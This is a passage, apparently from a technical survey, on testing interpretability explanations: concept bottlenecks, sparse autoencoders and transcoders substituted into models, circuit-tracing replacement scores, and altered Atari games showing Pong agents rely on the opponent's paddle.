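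The recovered share can also be calculated using action agreement instead of return. If a guess matches the original policy's action 50% of the time and a predictor that receives only the concept scores matches it 90% of the time, the concepts recover 40 of the possible 50 percentage points, or 80% of the policy's behaviour.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that are complete and easy to interpret. Their method, ConceptSHAP, then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts.

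Completeness comes closer than the return of a new bottleneck policy to measuring how well concepts explain the original policy, because its target is the original policy's output. But it still measures only sufficiency, so a concept based on the robot's unused distance sensor would count as fully complete.

Soft scores can also inflate completeness. Mahinpei and colleagues found that soft scores for random concepts capture much of the data's structure, and that this leakage grows with the number of concepts. An evaluator should therefore compare the chosen concepts with the same number of random ones, just as a test of selected pixels needs a comparison with the same number of random pixels.

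### Bottlenecks without names

A narrow layer can preserve a policy's return even when nothing in it has a name. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) show this in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*. They take the output z of a policy's first layers, which has D numbers, and reduce it to k numbers:

h = Bᵀz

B is a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length one, chosen at random before training and then kept fixed. The rest of the policy receives only h, and the whole network learns from reward without concept labels.

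They trained each version with ten random seeds and compared it with the same agent without the bottleneck. On a set of simple control tasks, performance was poor with k = 1 but fully recovered with k = 2. In simplified Atari games, the agent needed between one and three numbers. In full Atari games and simulated robot tasks, learning failed when k was too small and recovered above a threshold. This threshold varied by task but was always small compared with the original 512 or 256 numbers.

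Their theory gives a partial explanation. If the best value function is a linear function of the features z, and the matrix that defines it has rank r, then any k ≥ r is enough. They can't verify this assumption directly in trained networks, but the recovery at small widths is consistent with it.

Todorov and Sabatelli plotted the two numbers for some of the agents and found that states lay on thin curves along which the expected return changed smoothly. But the individual numbers did not correspond to anything meaningful in the environment.

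These results matter for named bottlenecks because a joint concept policy with soft scores and λ near zero is almost the same as an unnamed bottleneck. Its k scores have labels, but they can encode any information that helps the policy earn reward. If k is above the threshold for the task, we should expect a small performance gap whether or not the labels are accurate.

An unnamed bottleneck of the same width is therefore a useful control. If it reaches the full return and the named one doesn't, the layer is wide enough, and the problem is more likely to be the choice of concepts or errors in predicting them. If both reach the full return, the evidence for the names has to come from concept accuracy, interventions and checks for leakage.

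## Replacing internal activations with learned features

A concept bottleneck usually means training a new policy. To test an existing policy, an evaluator can leave its weights alone and rewrite the information that passes between its layers:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations, the numbers it outputs, on many inputs.
2. Train a second network to rebuild each set of activations from a few learned features.
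3. Run the original network again, but replace the activations at the chosen layer with the rebuilt version.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how much performance drops.

Replacing activations with learned features tests the original network more directly than retraining does, because the later layers keep their weights and can't learn to use other information. For example, if the learned features left out what the delivery robot's camera shows, the original policy couldn't learn to rely on the distance sensor instead, as a retrained one could.

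Most results so far come from language models. A language model resembles a policy in that it picks one token after another, but researchers usually evaluate it by its predictions rather than by a return.

### The encoder and decoder

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. In the notation of O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

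f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x, but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

where S(f) is a penalty for active features. Some designs, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the others to zero.

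For example, suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third, but the penalty is lower for the third direction alone. Researchers want long dictionaries because networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several concepts.

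### Loss recovered

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. O'Neill and colleagues use a common score that compares three losses: with the original activations, with the reconstruction, and with the activations set to zero.

loss recovered = 1 − (CE(reconstruction) − CE(original)) / (CE(zeroed) − CE(original))

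If the loss is 3.0 with the layer intact, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the layer zeroed, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/7.0, or 95.7%. This is the same formula as the recovered share from earlier, with the zeroed network as the baseline instead of the random policy.

A loss increase of 0.3 means that the model typically gives the right token about 26% less probability than before. The score still looks close to perfect because zeroing the activations can destroy nearly everything the earlier layers have computed, which makes the denominator very large. If the evaluator replaced the activations with their average instead, and this gave a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction would score only 85%.

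With such a destructive baseline, very different autoencoders can have almost the same score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained one design on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. It recovered 99.3% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. About 1,300 to 1,400 features were active at a time in a layer of 2,304 numbers, so the autoencoder hardly simplified the activations. Evaluators should therefore report the number of active features along with the loss.

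Researchers can also express the damage as the amount of training a model would need to reach the same loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) measures that training in compute, while *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures it in data. Paulo and Belrose put one autoencoder into Pythia-160M, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The altered model did about as well as a copy that had seen 10% of the training data.

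This measure makes the damage much easier to see, but it can exaggerate small differences. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so a modest increase in loss can be equivalent to undoing most of the training. Paulo and Belrose also note that the loss of the Pythia copies does not fall steadily on their test prompts, which makes the percentages approximate.

When a network has a clear task, an evaluator can measure its performance directly. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did this with a network that reads recordings from the visual cortex of mice and predicts what the mice were watching. The original network identified the direction and the speed of moving stripes each about 45% of the time. With the autoencoder inserted, both accuracies stayed above 40%. Chance was 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed, so the features recovered at least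 85% and 80% of the performance above chance, respectively.

Training data also affects how much an autoencoder misses. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on medical text alone, which explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones did. For a policy, it would make sense to train the autoencoder on states the policy visits and test it on separate episodes.

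### Comparison with partly random autoencoders

Random pixel rankings were hard for attribution methods to beat, and autoencoders need a similar comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK found 43% of the true features, but the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

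They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In some versions, they froze the encoder or the decoder completely. In others, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In one setting, explained variance was 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder, 0.79 for the soft-frozen one, and about 0.6 for the two with a completely frozen part.

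The soft-frozen features were also nearly as easy to describe as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then had another copy of the model use the description to predict which passages activate the feature. For one design, the predictions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen features and 90% for fully trained ones.

They also tried stricter limits on how far the decoder directions could move. The editing score in the table measures whether changing an autoencoder's features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others:

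| Decoder directions | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| Cosine with random start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| Completely frozen | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right for the description and editing scores, which are nearly the same for the fully trained autoencoder and the soft-frozen one. The evidence is weaker for reconstruction, where the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons.

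The soft-frozen autoencoder also isn't entirely random, because its encoder trains freely and its decoder can still learn a good deal. A decoder direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

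Even so, the comparison makes a score of 0.85 less impressive. The soft-frozen version leaves 21% of the variation unexplained and full training leaves 15%, so full training removes less than a third of the soft-frozen version's error. An evaluator who substitutes features into a policy could run the same check by repeating the substitution with a partly frozen autoencoder.

### Similar behaviour from different features

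Ghosh and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that preserve a network's behaviour equally well have found the same features. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. Even with only 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did.

To compare the features, they paired each one with a feature in the reference, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner. It is a strict match if, in addition, both pairs of directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. For two designs on Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

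| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature and its counterpart can have completely different meanings. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens was described as relating to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart in the reference was described as relating to mathematical expressions and code.

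For example, a dictionary with only the first two directions rebuilds the earlier activation (1.2, 1.6) from two features, and a dictionary with the third direction can rebuild it from one. The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so we can't measure the network's behaviour to find out which dictionary describes it better.

The match rates may even be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests that the autoencoders started from the same random weights, which would make their features more alike. Earlier work they cite found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights learn substantially different features. More recent work they cite is somewhat reassuring, because it found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction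 and that groups of them span much the same directions in each training run.

An explanation that names individual features therefore needs its own check. For example, an evaluator could train several autoencoders from different starting weights and report only the features that appear in most of them.

### Features with and without an adequate description

Rebuilding a layer from all its learned features tests whether the dictionary can stand in for the layer, but not whether anyone understands the features. They begin as numbered directions, and a person or a language model has to describe them. It therefore helps to split the increase in loss into two parts:

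dictionary cost = loss(all learned features) − loss(original)

description cost = loss(descriptions only) − loss(all learned features)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with all learned features, and 4.1 with descriptions only. The dictionary then adds 0.3 to the loss, and the descriptions add another 0.8. A report that gave only the 0.3 increase would make the layer look much better understood than it is.

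One way to measure how much is lost by relying on descriptions is to drop every feature that lacks an adequate one. This still uses the measured strengths of the remaining features, which may depend on things their descriptions leave out. Paulo and Belrose ran a stricter test by predicting the feature strengths from the descriptions.

They used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates a computation instead of copying activations. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. The procedure was:

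1. Train a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to imitate one MLP in Pythia-160M.
2. Have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a one-sentence description of it.
3. Give Llama 3 8B, another language model, the description and a new passage, and ask it to rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
4. Rescale the ratings so that each feature is active about as often and as strongly as it really is, and keep the top 32.
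5. Feed these predicted strengths to the transcoder's decoder, and measure the model's loss.

They compared each version of the model with copies of Pythia from earlier in training:

| What replaces the MLP | Equivalent share of training data |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real feature strengths | about 25% |
| Transcoder with strengths predicted from descriptions | 10–15% |
| Zero | similar to predicted strengths |
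| Predicted strengths without rescaling | almost none |

The descriptions therefore did little better than deleting the MLP, so the loss recovered would be close to zero if the deleted MLP were the baseline. Deleting an MLP is much milder than zeroing all the activations at a layer, because an MLP only adds its output to information that continues past it.

False alarms seem to be the main problem. Even if the predictor correctly recognised inactive features 99% of the time, it would wrongly activate about 327 of the 32,768 features at each token, ten times the number that should be active. Its actual accuracy on inactive features was about 80%, which implies roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling removes most of them, but also many correct predictions.

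Paulo and Belrose also predicted the strengths of only some features and kept the real strengths of the rest. When they chose which features to predict at random, the model did worse than when they set the same share of features to zero, so assuming that these features were never active worked better than relying on their descriptions. Choosing the features with the best descriptions improved the results, to about as good as setting features to zero.

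These results may partly reflect the limits of the tools. Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models, and a one-sentence description leaves little room for detail. Rescaling also depended on a fairly small sample of ratings. When Paulo and Belrose used the real distribution of feature strengths instead, the model did better than with zeroing. A repeat with stronger models and longer descriptions would probably recover more.

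But a description can predict a feature's strengths perfectly and still be false. For example, the delivery robot's network might have a feature that is active whenever the camera reads "blocked", and someone might describe it as "the distance sensor reads blocked". If the two sensors have always agreed, the strengths predicted from this description would be exactly right and the robot would drive normally. The later layers belong to the original policy, but the test doesn't check what made the feature active.

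A description can also cover when a feature is active but not what it does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and scored each on how well descriptions predicted when its features were active and how well those features steered a model's writing towards a topic. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.30, which means that in a random pair of autoencoders, the one with better descriptions was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they used only the features with the strongest effects on the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared.

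### Replacement models and error terms

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went beyond a single layer and replaced all the MLPs in a language model at once. They work at Anthropic, and their aim was to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

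ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ}·a_1 + W_{2→ℓ}·a_2 + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ}·a_ℓ

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, a_1 to a_ℓ are the feature strengths at layers 1 to ℓ, and each W is a decoder matrix. The attention parts of the model are unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model.

For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. This is a form of action agreement, but the cases were unusually hard because the test used only prompts where the original model was right with less than 80% confidence, so a small change could alter its top choice. Agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

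Errors in one layer also change the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up. To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's real output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the local replacement model adds an error term of 0.8. It also fixes the attention patterns at their values from the original run.

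Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also distinguishes a full replacement model from a local one. The local model's output always matches the original's exactly, because the error terms make up any difference. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match, with an error term of 5.0. Matching output from a local replacement model is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

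The useful question is how much of the answer comes from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the influences between input tokens, features, error terms and the output, and compute two scores from it:

- The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens by way of features, without starting at an error term.
- The **completeness score** gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to each important part of the graph comes from features or tokens instead of error terms.

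On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Replacement scores may be lower because errors compound along a path. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error terms, and 41% along a four-step path. Cross-layer features tend to shorten the paths. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

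A graph small enough for people to read explains less. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default version, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70. The explained share also depends on the input. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. An explained share measured on ordinary inputs may therefore not predict much about the share on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

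Both scores also leave out some unexplained parts of the computation, including how the model forms its attention patterns. Because these patterns come from the original run, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it identified that option as correct.

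To check whether the graph matches how the original model works, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Shorter paths may also be misleading. In an example about capital cities, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version reduced this to a single step. If the original model does reinforce these features over several layers, the simpler graph describes it less accurately.

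### Game-playing agents and robots

For a policy, the corresponding test would be to substitute the rebuilt activations at every step and let the policy act. The evaluator needs to measure the return or the success rate, even if explained variance is high on recorded states, because small errors can compound once the policy acts.

Several studies in 2026 trained sparse autoencoders on agents, but for other purposes. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent typically tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its first move. They trained the autoencoder on saved activations after the agent had finished playing, so the autoencoder's reconstructions never influenced a move.

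Their results are about probing, or checking what information the features contain. They selected features that were at least 80% precise for some concept, such as a particular bucket. For the bucket concepts, at least one selected feature was active in every relevant decision. But when any of the selected features was active, the concept was present only about half the time, since each feature adds its own false alarms.

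The game would be a convenient place to try substitution. It has nine objects to sort, and even an ideal agent averages half a rejected move per game because it has to guess the rule at first. An evaluator could insert the autoencoder and count how many more moves the game rejects.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also used probing, in this case to predict failures. They recorded 500 attempts at simulated household tasks by OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The autoencoder's features predicted failure about as well as the raw activations did, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.80. This shows that the features retain information about failure, but not that they retain everything the policy needs to act. They also averaged the activations over all the image tokens before training the autoencoder, so its output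 couldn't directly replace the separate activations that the next layer takes as input.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested features in closed loop, meaning while the robot was acting. Normally the policy runs unchanged and the autoencoder only monitors it. To check a feature's name, the researchers held that feature at a high value and watched how the arm moved. With OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding random features at the same strength did not steer the arm.

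This is strong evidence that the policy responds to these features. It doesn't test whether the features are enough to reproduce the policy's behavior, because the policy can still use the rest of its activations while one feature changes. A policy could respond strongly to a "move left" feature and still depend on many others that the autoencoder didn't capture.

Researchers also disagree about how general such features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues had found that most features in robot policies respond only to a few particular episodes or scenes, and that fewer than one in 200 were general in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low count to averaging the activations over tokens, and report many general features when they train the autoencoder on each token separately. An evaluator could help settle the matter through substitution, by keeping only the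 features whose names remain accurate on new episodes, setting the others to zero, and measuring how often the robot still completes its tasks.

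## When a rebuilt policy succeeds for different reasons

A policy rebuilt from the explained features can succeed even if the original uses different ones. Pong is a real example, unlike the hypothetical delivery robot. Each side in Pong moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to distill a decision tree that scored a perfect 21 using only the ball and its own paddle, so those features are enough to play the game. Delfosse and colleagues studied different agents, which had access to the whole game, and found that they had come to depend on the opponent's paddle.

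### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot, an agent that acts on named concepts. In the state they examined, the tree chose its move mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two was 99.6%, and two rank correlations were 99.5% and 96.4%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide to the ball's position.

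They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but they didn't show that the agents couldn't play without it.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and trained new agents, which played well both in the normal game and when the opponent was hidden. Another solution was to leave the opponent in the list and add a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Those agents did not rely on the opponent either, so the features a policy uses can depend on how it is trained as well as on its inputs.

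Suppose an engineer had said that one of the original agents plays by watching the ball and its own paddle. Rebuilding would have supported this explanation, since agents without access to the opponent did about as well in the normal game as the unguided SCoBots. But the original agents could not play without seeing the opponent, so the explanation would have been wrong or at least incomplete.

Delfosse and colleagues tested only other agents, so their results don't show whether the network behind the VIPER tree also followed the opponent. Still, this behavior seems fairly common. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another strong Pong agent with memory as constantly checking the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard, although neither is necessary for winning.

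Hiding the opponent also doesn't show that the agents ignored the ball, since they may have needed both. An evaluator could test this by hiding only the ball from the original agents.

### Hidden and stationary opponents

A Pong screen with only one paddle is an out-of-distribution input. An agent that followed the ball might also fail on it, because the missing paddle disturbs its network.

This is a reasonable objection, because networks can fail after changes that remove no relevant information. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the colour of the paddle and ball in Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The score of one type of agent fell from 391 points to 4. The ball moved as before, so the agents probably failed to recognise it or the paddle.

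A second version of Pong avoids much of this problem. The opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again once the agent has hit the ball back. All the objects still look normal, but the opponent's vertical position no longer follows the ball while the agent is trying to intercept it. *HackAtari* (2024) is the toolkit that provides these altered games. It changes each game's memory while the game runs, because the source code isn't public.

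Blüml and colleagues ran six types of agent on this version without retraining them. DQN learns to estimate the return from each action, and C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of it. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

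Five of the six collapsed, as we would expect if they followed the opponent. Such an agent would wait near the height where the opponent last hit the ball and return only the balls that arrived there. This may be why the scores were a little above −21.

The objection is still partly valid, because the agents had rarely seen the opponent's paddle far from the height of the ball. But no test can avoid this problem entirely, because if two features always agree in training, any situation that separates them will be new to the policy, like the glass door in the robot example.

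Novelty alone is a less convincing explanation here, however, because some agents coped with the change. IMPALA lost only three points, although the 95% confidence intervals were wide (7 to 11 before and 1 to 10 after). PPO agents that saw the objects with the background masked out fell only from 18 to 12. Further evidence comes from the SCoBot's tree, which explicitly compares the paddles' heights and can be read without altering the game. It therefore seems very likely that most of these agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

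The direction of an agent's mistakes could provide a more specific test. An evaluator could keep the ball's path the same and place the opponent's paddle higher. An agent that follows the opponent should then move up, whereas a confused agent might move either way.

### Other simplified games

Blüml and colleagues tested 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of which should have been no harder than the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, but IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields three pixels to the right, and DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475.

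To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, researchers recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal and altered versions for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, including Pong. This is good evidence that greater difficulty didn't cause the agents' losses. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because people have prior knowledge of things like stationary cars that the networks lack.

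Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This fits the Pong results well, but some of the other losses have different explanations. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo, but agents typically earn points by punching monkeys instead. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, none of the six types of agent scored more than 81 points, compared with 6,000 to 14,000 before. The drop shows what the agents had learned to do for reward, but not which features they used to do it. The Space Invaders result may show only that DQN is sensitive to the exact position of pixels.

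Altering the environment therefore works best when the evaluator is testing a specific explanation and includes a control. In Pong, the control could be a similarly large change to the scoreboard. If that also made the agent collapse, its collapse against a stationary opponent would be little evidence that it relied on the opponent's paddle. The subset policies in ReCCoVER could serve as another comparison.

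### What each result supports

A rebuilt policy can match the original in return, in actions, in both or in neither:

| Return | Actions | What the result supports | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Match | The explained features are enough to do the task and to reproduce the original's actions in the tested states. | The original uses other features with the same information; the choice or scores of the features leak the answer; the tests missed rare states. |
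| Matches | Differ | The features are enough to do the task. | The original uses features outside the list; several actions work equally well; the original acts partly at random. |
| Falls short | Match | The features are enough to reproduce most of the original's recorded decisions. | The few mistakes are costly; small errors compound; the rebuilt policy learned a rule that works only on recorded data. |
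| Falls short | Differ | The list may leave out something important. | The learner is too weak; there were too few training runs; the features contain measurement errors. |

**Both match.** This is the best result for an explanation, but redundant features can make it almost worthless as evidence of what the original uses. How much a pass should change our minds depends on how likely a false explanation was to pass:

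odds after = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and a true one passes the rebuilding test 95% of the time. If a false one passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is true from 50% to 83%. If the features are redundant and a false explanation also passes 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

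An evaluator can roughly estimate the second probability by rebuilding policies from rival lists. In Pong, the obvious rival list has the two paddles but not the ball. The paddles' heights carry nearly the same information as the ball's height, so a policy rebuilt from them might play well too. If both lists pass, the evaluator can't tell from rebuilding which one the original policy uses.

Redundancy can even mislead methods designed to find causes. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) fitted equations to the memory of Atari games to recover the games' own rules. From one episode of Pong, about 8,000 steps, their method produced an equation that set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's speed. The opponent actually moves towards the ball, but the two speeds nearly always match, and the method selected the simpler equation. As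 one solution, they propose changing the ball's speed directly and observing how the opponent responds.

The other two explanations need different checks. Using one fixed list of features for every state prevents mask leakage, although soft concept scores can still leak information. Rare states require a deliberate search. One such search found that a tree with a perfect return in toy Pong could still miss the ball.

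A rebuilt policy may match the original's return but not its actions. This is unsurprising if it learned from reward, because it never saw the original's actions. If it was meant to imitate the original, persistent disagreement is more informative, since it may mean that the original uses something other than the listed features. The evaluator should first check how predictable the original is. If the original has two actions and picks its preferred one 90% of the time in every state, even the best imitator will agree with it only 90% of the time on average.

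If the rebuilt policy matches the original's actions but not its performance, the list of features may still be right, because a few mistakes can ruin an episode. The list may also be wrong, as it was for the imitator that braked whenever the dashboard light was on. Comparing the two policies in states that the rebuilt policy reaches can help distinguish these cases.

### Why failure is ambiguous

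A policy can do badly even with access to everything, so a rebuilt policy that matches neither the return nor the actions doesn't show that the explanation left something out. C51 scored only 5 in normal Pong, although it saw the same screen as MDQN, which scored 20. If someone had used C51 to rebuild a policy from only the ball and one paddle and it had scored 5, they might have blamed the score on the missing opponent.

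Short training can have the same effect. Deep agents trained with PPO scored 790 in Kangaroo after 20 million frames in Delfosse and colleagues' study, and 13,525 after 200 million frames in Blüml and colleagues' study. The studies differed in other ways too, but an evaluator who compared a briefly trained rebuilt policy with a long-trained original could easily mistake the difference in training for a difference in features.

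The control described earlier, a policy rebuilt from all the original features, helps to separate these causes if both versions get the same learner, the same amount of training and several random seeds. Inaccurate feature values need a separate check, because they can make a policy fail even when the list of concepts is right. This happened to LICORICE's CartPole policy when it had too few concept labels.

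If rebuilt policies still perform worse without certain features after these checks, the original policy may use those features, or they may only make the task easier for a new policy to learn. For example, information about the ball's speed might help a new Pong agent even if the original always follows the opponent.

A rebuilt policy's failure in an altered environment can also support an explanation. A policy that reproduces an opponent-following agent should fail when the opponent stops moving. The agents retrained without the opponent played better when it was hidden, but this made them worse models of the original agents. An evaluator should therefore check whether the rebuilt policy both succeeds and fails in the same situations as the original.

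### Changing game scenes to test saliency maps

An evaluator can also test the original policy without rebuilding it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this to check claims based on saliency maps (also called importance maps). In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

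Atrey and colleagues propose turning each claim into a prediction and testing it by changing the state of the game. The game then draws the new screen itself, so the picture is at least consistent with the game's rules, whereas painting over pixels can produce a scene that could never occur. The stationary opponent in Pong is a change to the game's state, while hiding the opponent is closer to painting over pixels. Atrey and colleagues also warn against changes that alter more than the evaluator intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

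They tested three claims on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, a player can score heavily by making a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. It became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.
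- **Avoiding nearby enemies.** In Amidar, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness were inconsistent, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.
- **Using the displayed score.** The score on the Amidar screen was often as bright as the player. The researchers fixed it at one value, reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. All four changes reduced the reward the agent earned over the first 1,000 steps, to different degrees, yet the brightness of the score hardly changed.

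The first two tests measure how the map responds, not how the agent acts. They are good evidence against using the map to conclude that the agent "aims at tunnels" or "watches for nearby enemies". But the agent might still avoid nearby enemies in a way the map doesn't show.

The third test measures the agent's performance, so it gives more evidence about the policy. Amidar is deterministic, and Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned which action goes with which score. Some of the drop in performance could come from unfamiliar inputs, such as a score that starts at 3,000 and falls. Even so, the result shows that the agent is sensitive to the score, which has no bearing on how to play.

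Rebuilding would probably miss the original agent's dependence on the displayed score in Amidar. A policy trained without the score could learn to play from the maze, the player and the enemies, and its success would make the score look irrelevant. Changing the score shown to the original agent reveals the dependence.

But changing the score doesn't show what else the agent needs. An explanation that listed only the score would pass this test, but a policy rebuilt from the score alone might play badly if the game varied. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that has a backup, as with the robot that swerves when either sensor reads "blocked". The evaluator also needs a simulator that allows such changes, whereas distillation can use recorded states and actions. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory, because they can remember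 earlier parts of the test.

### Predicting a policy's behaviour

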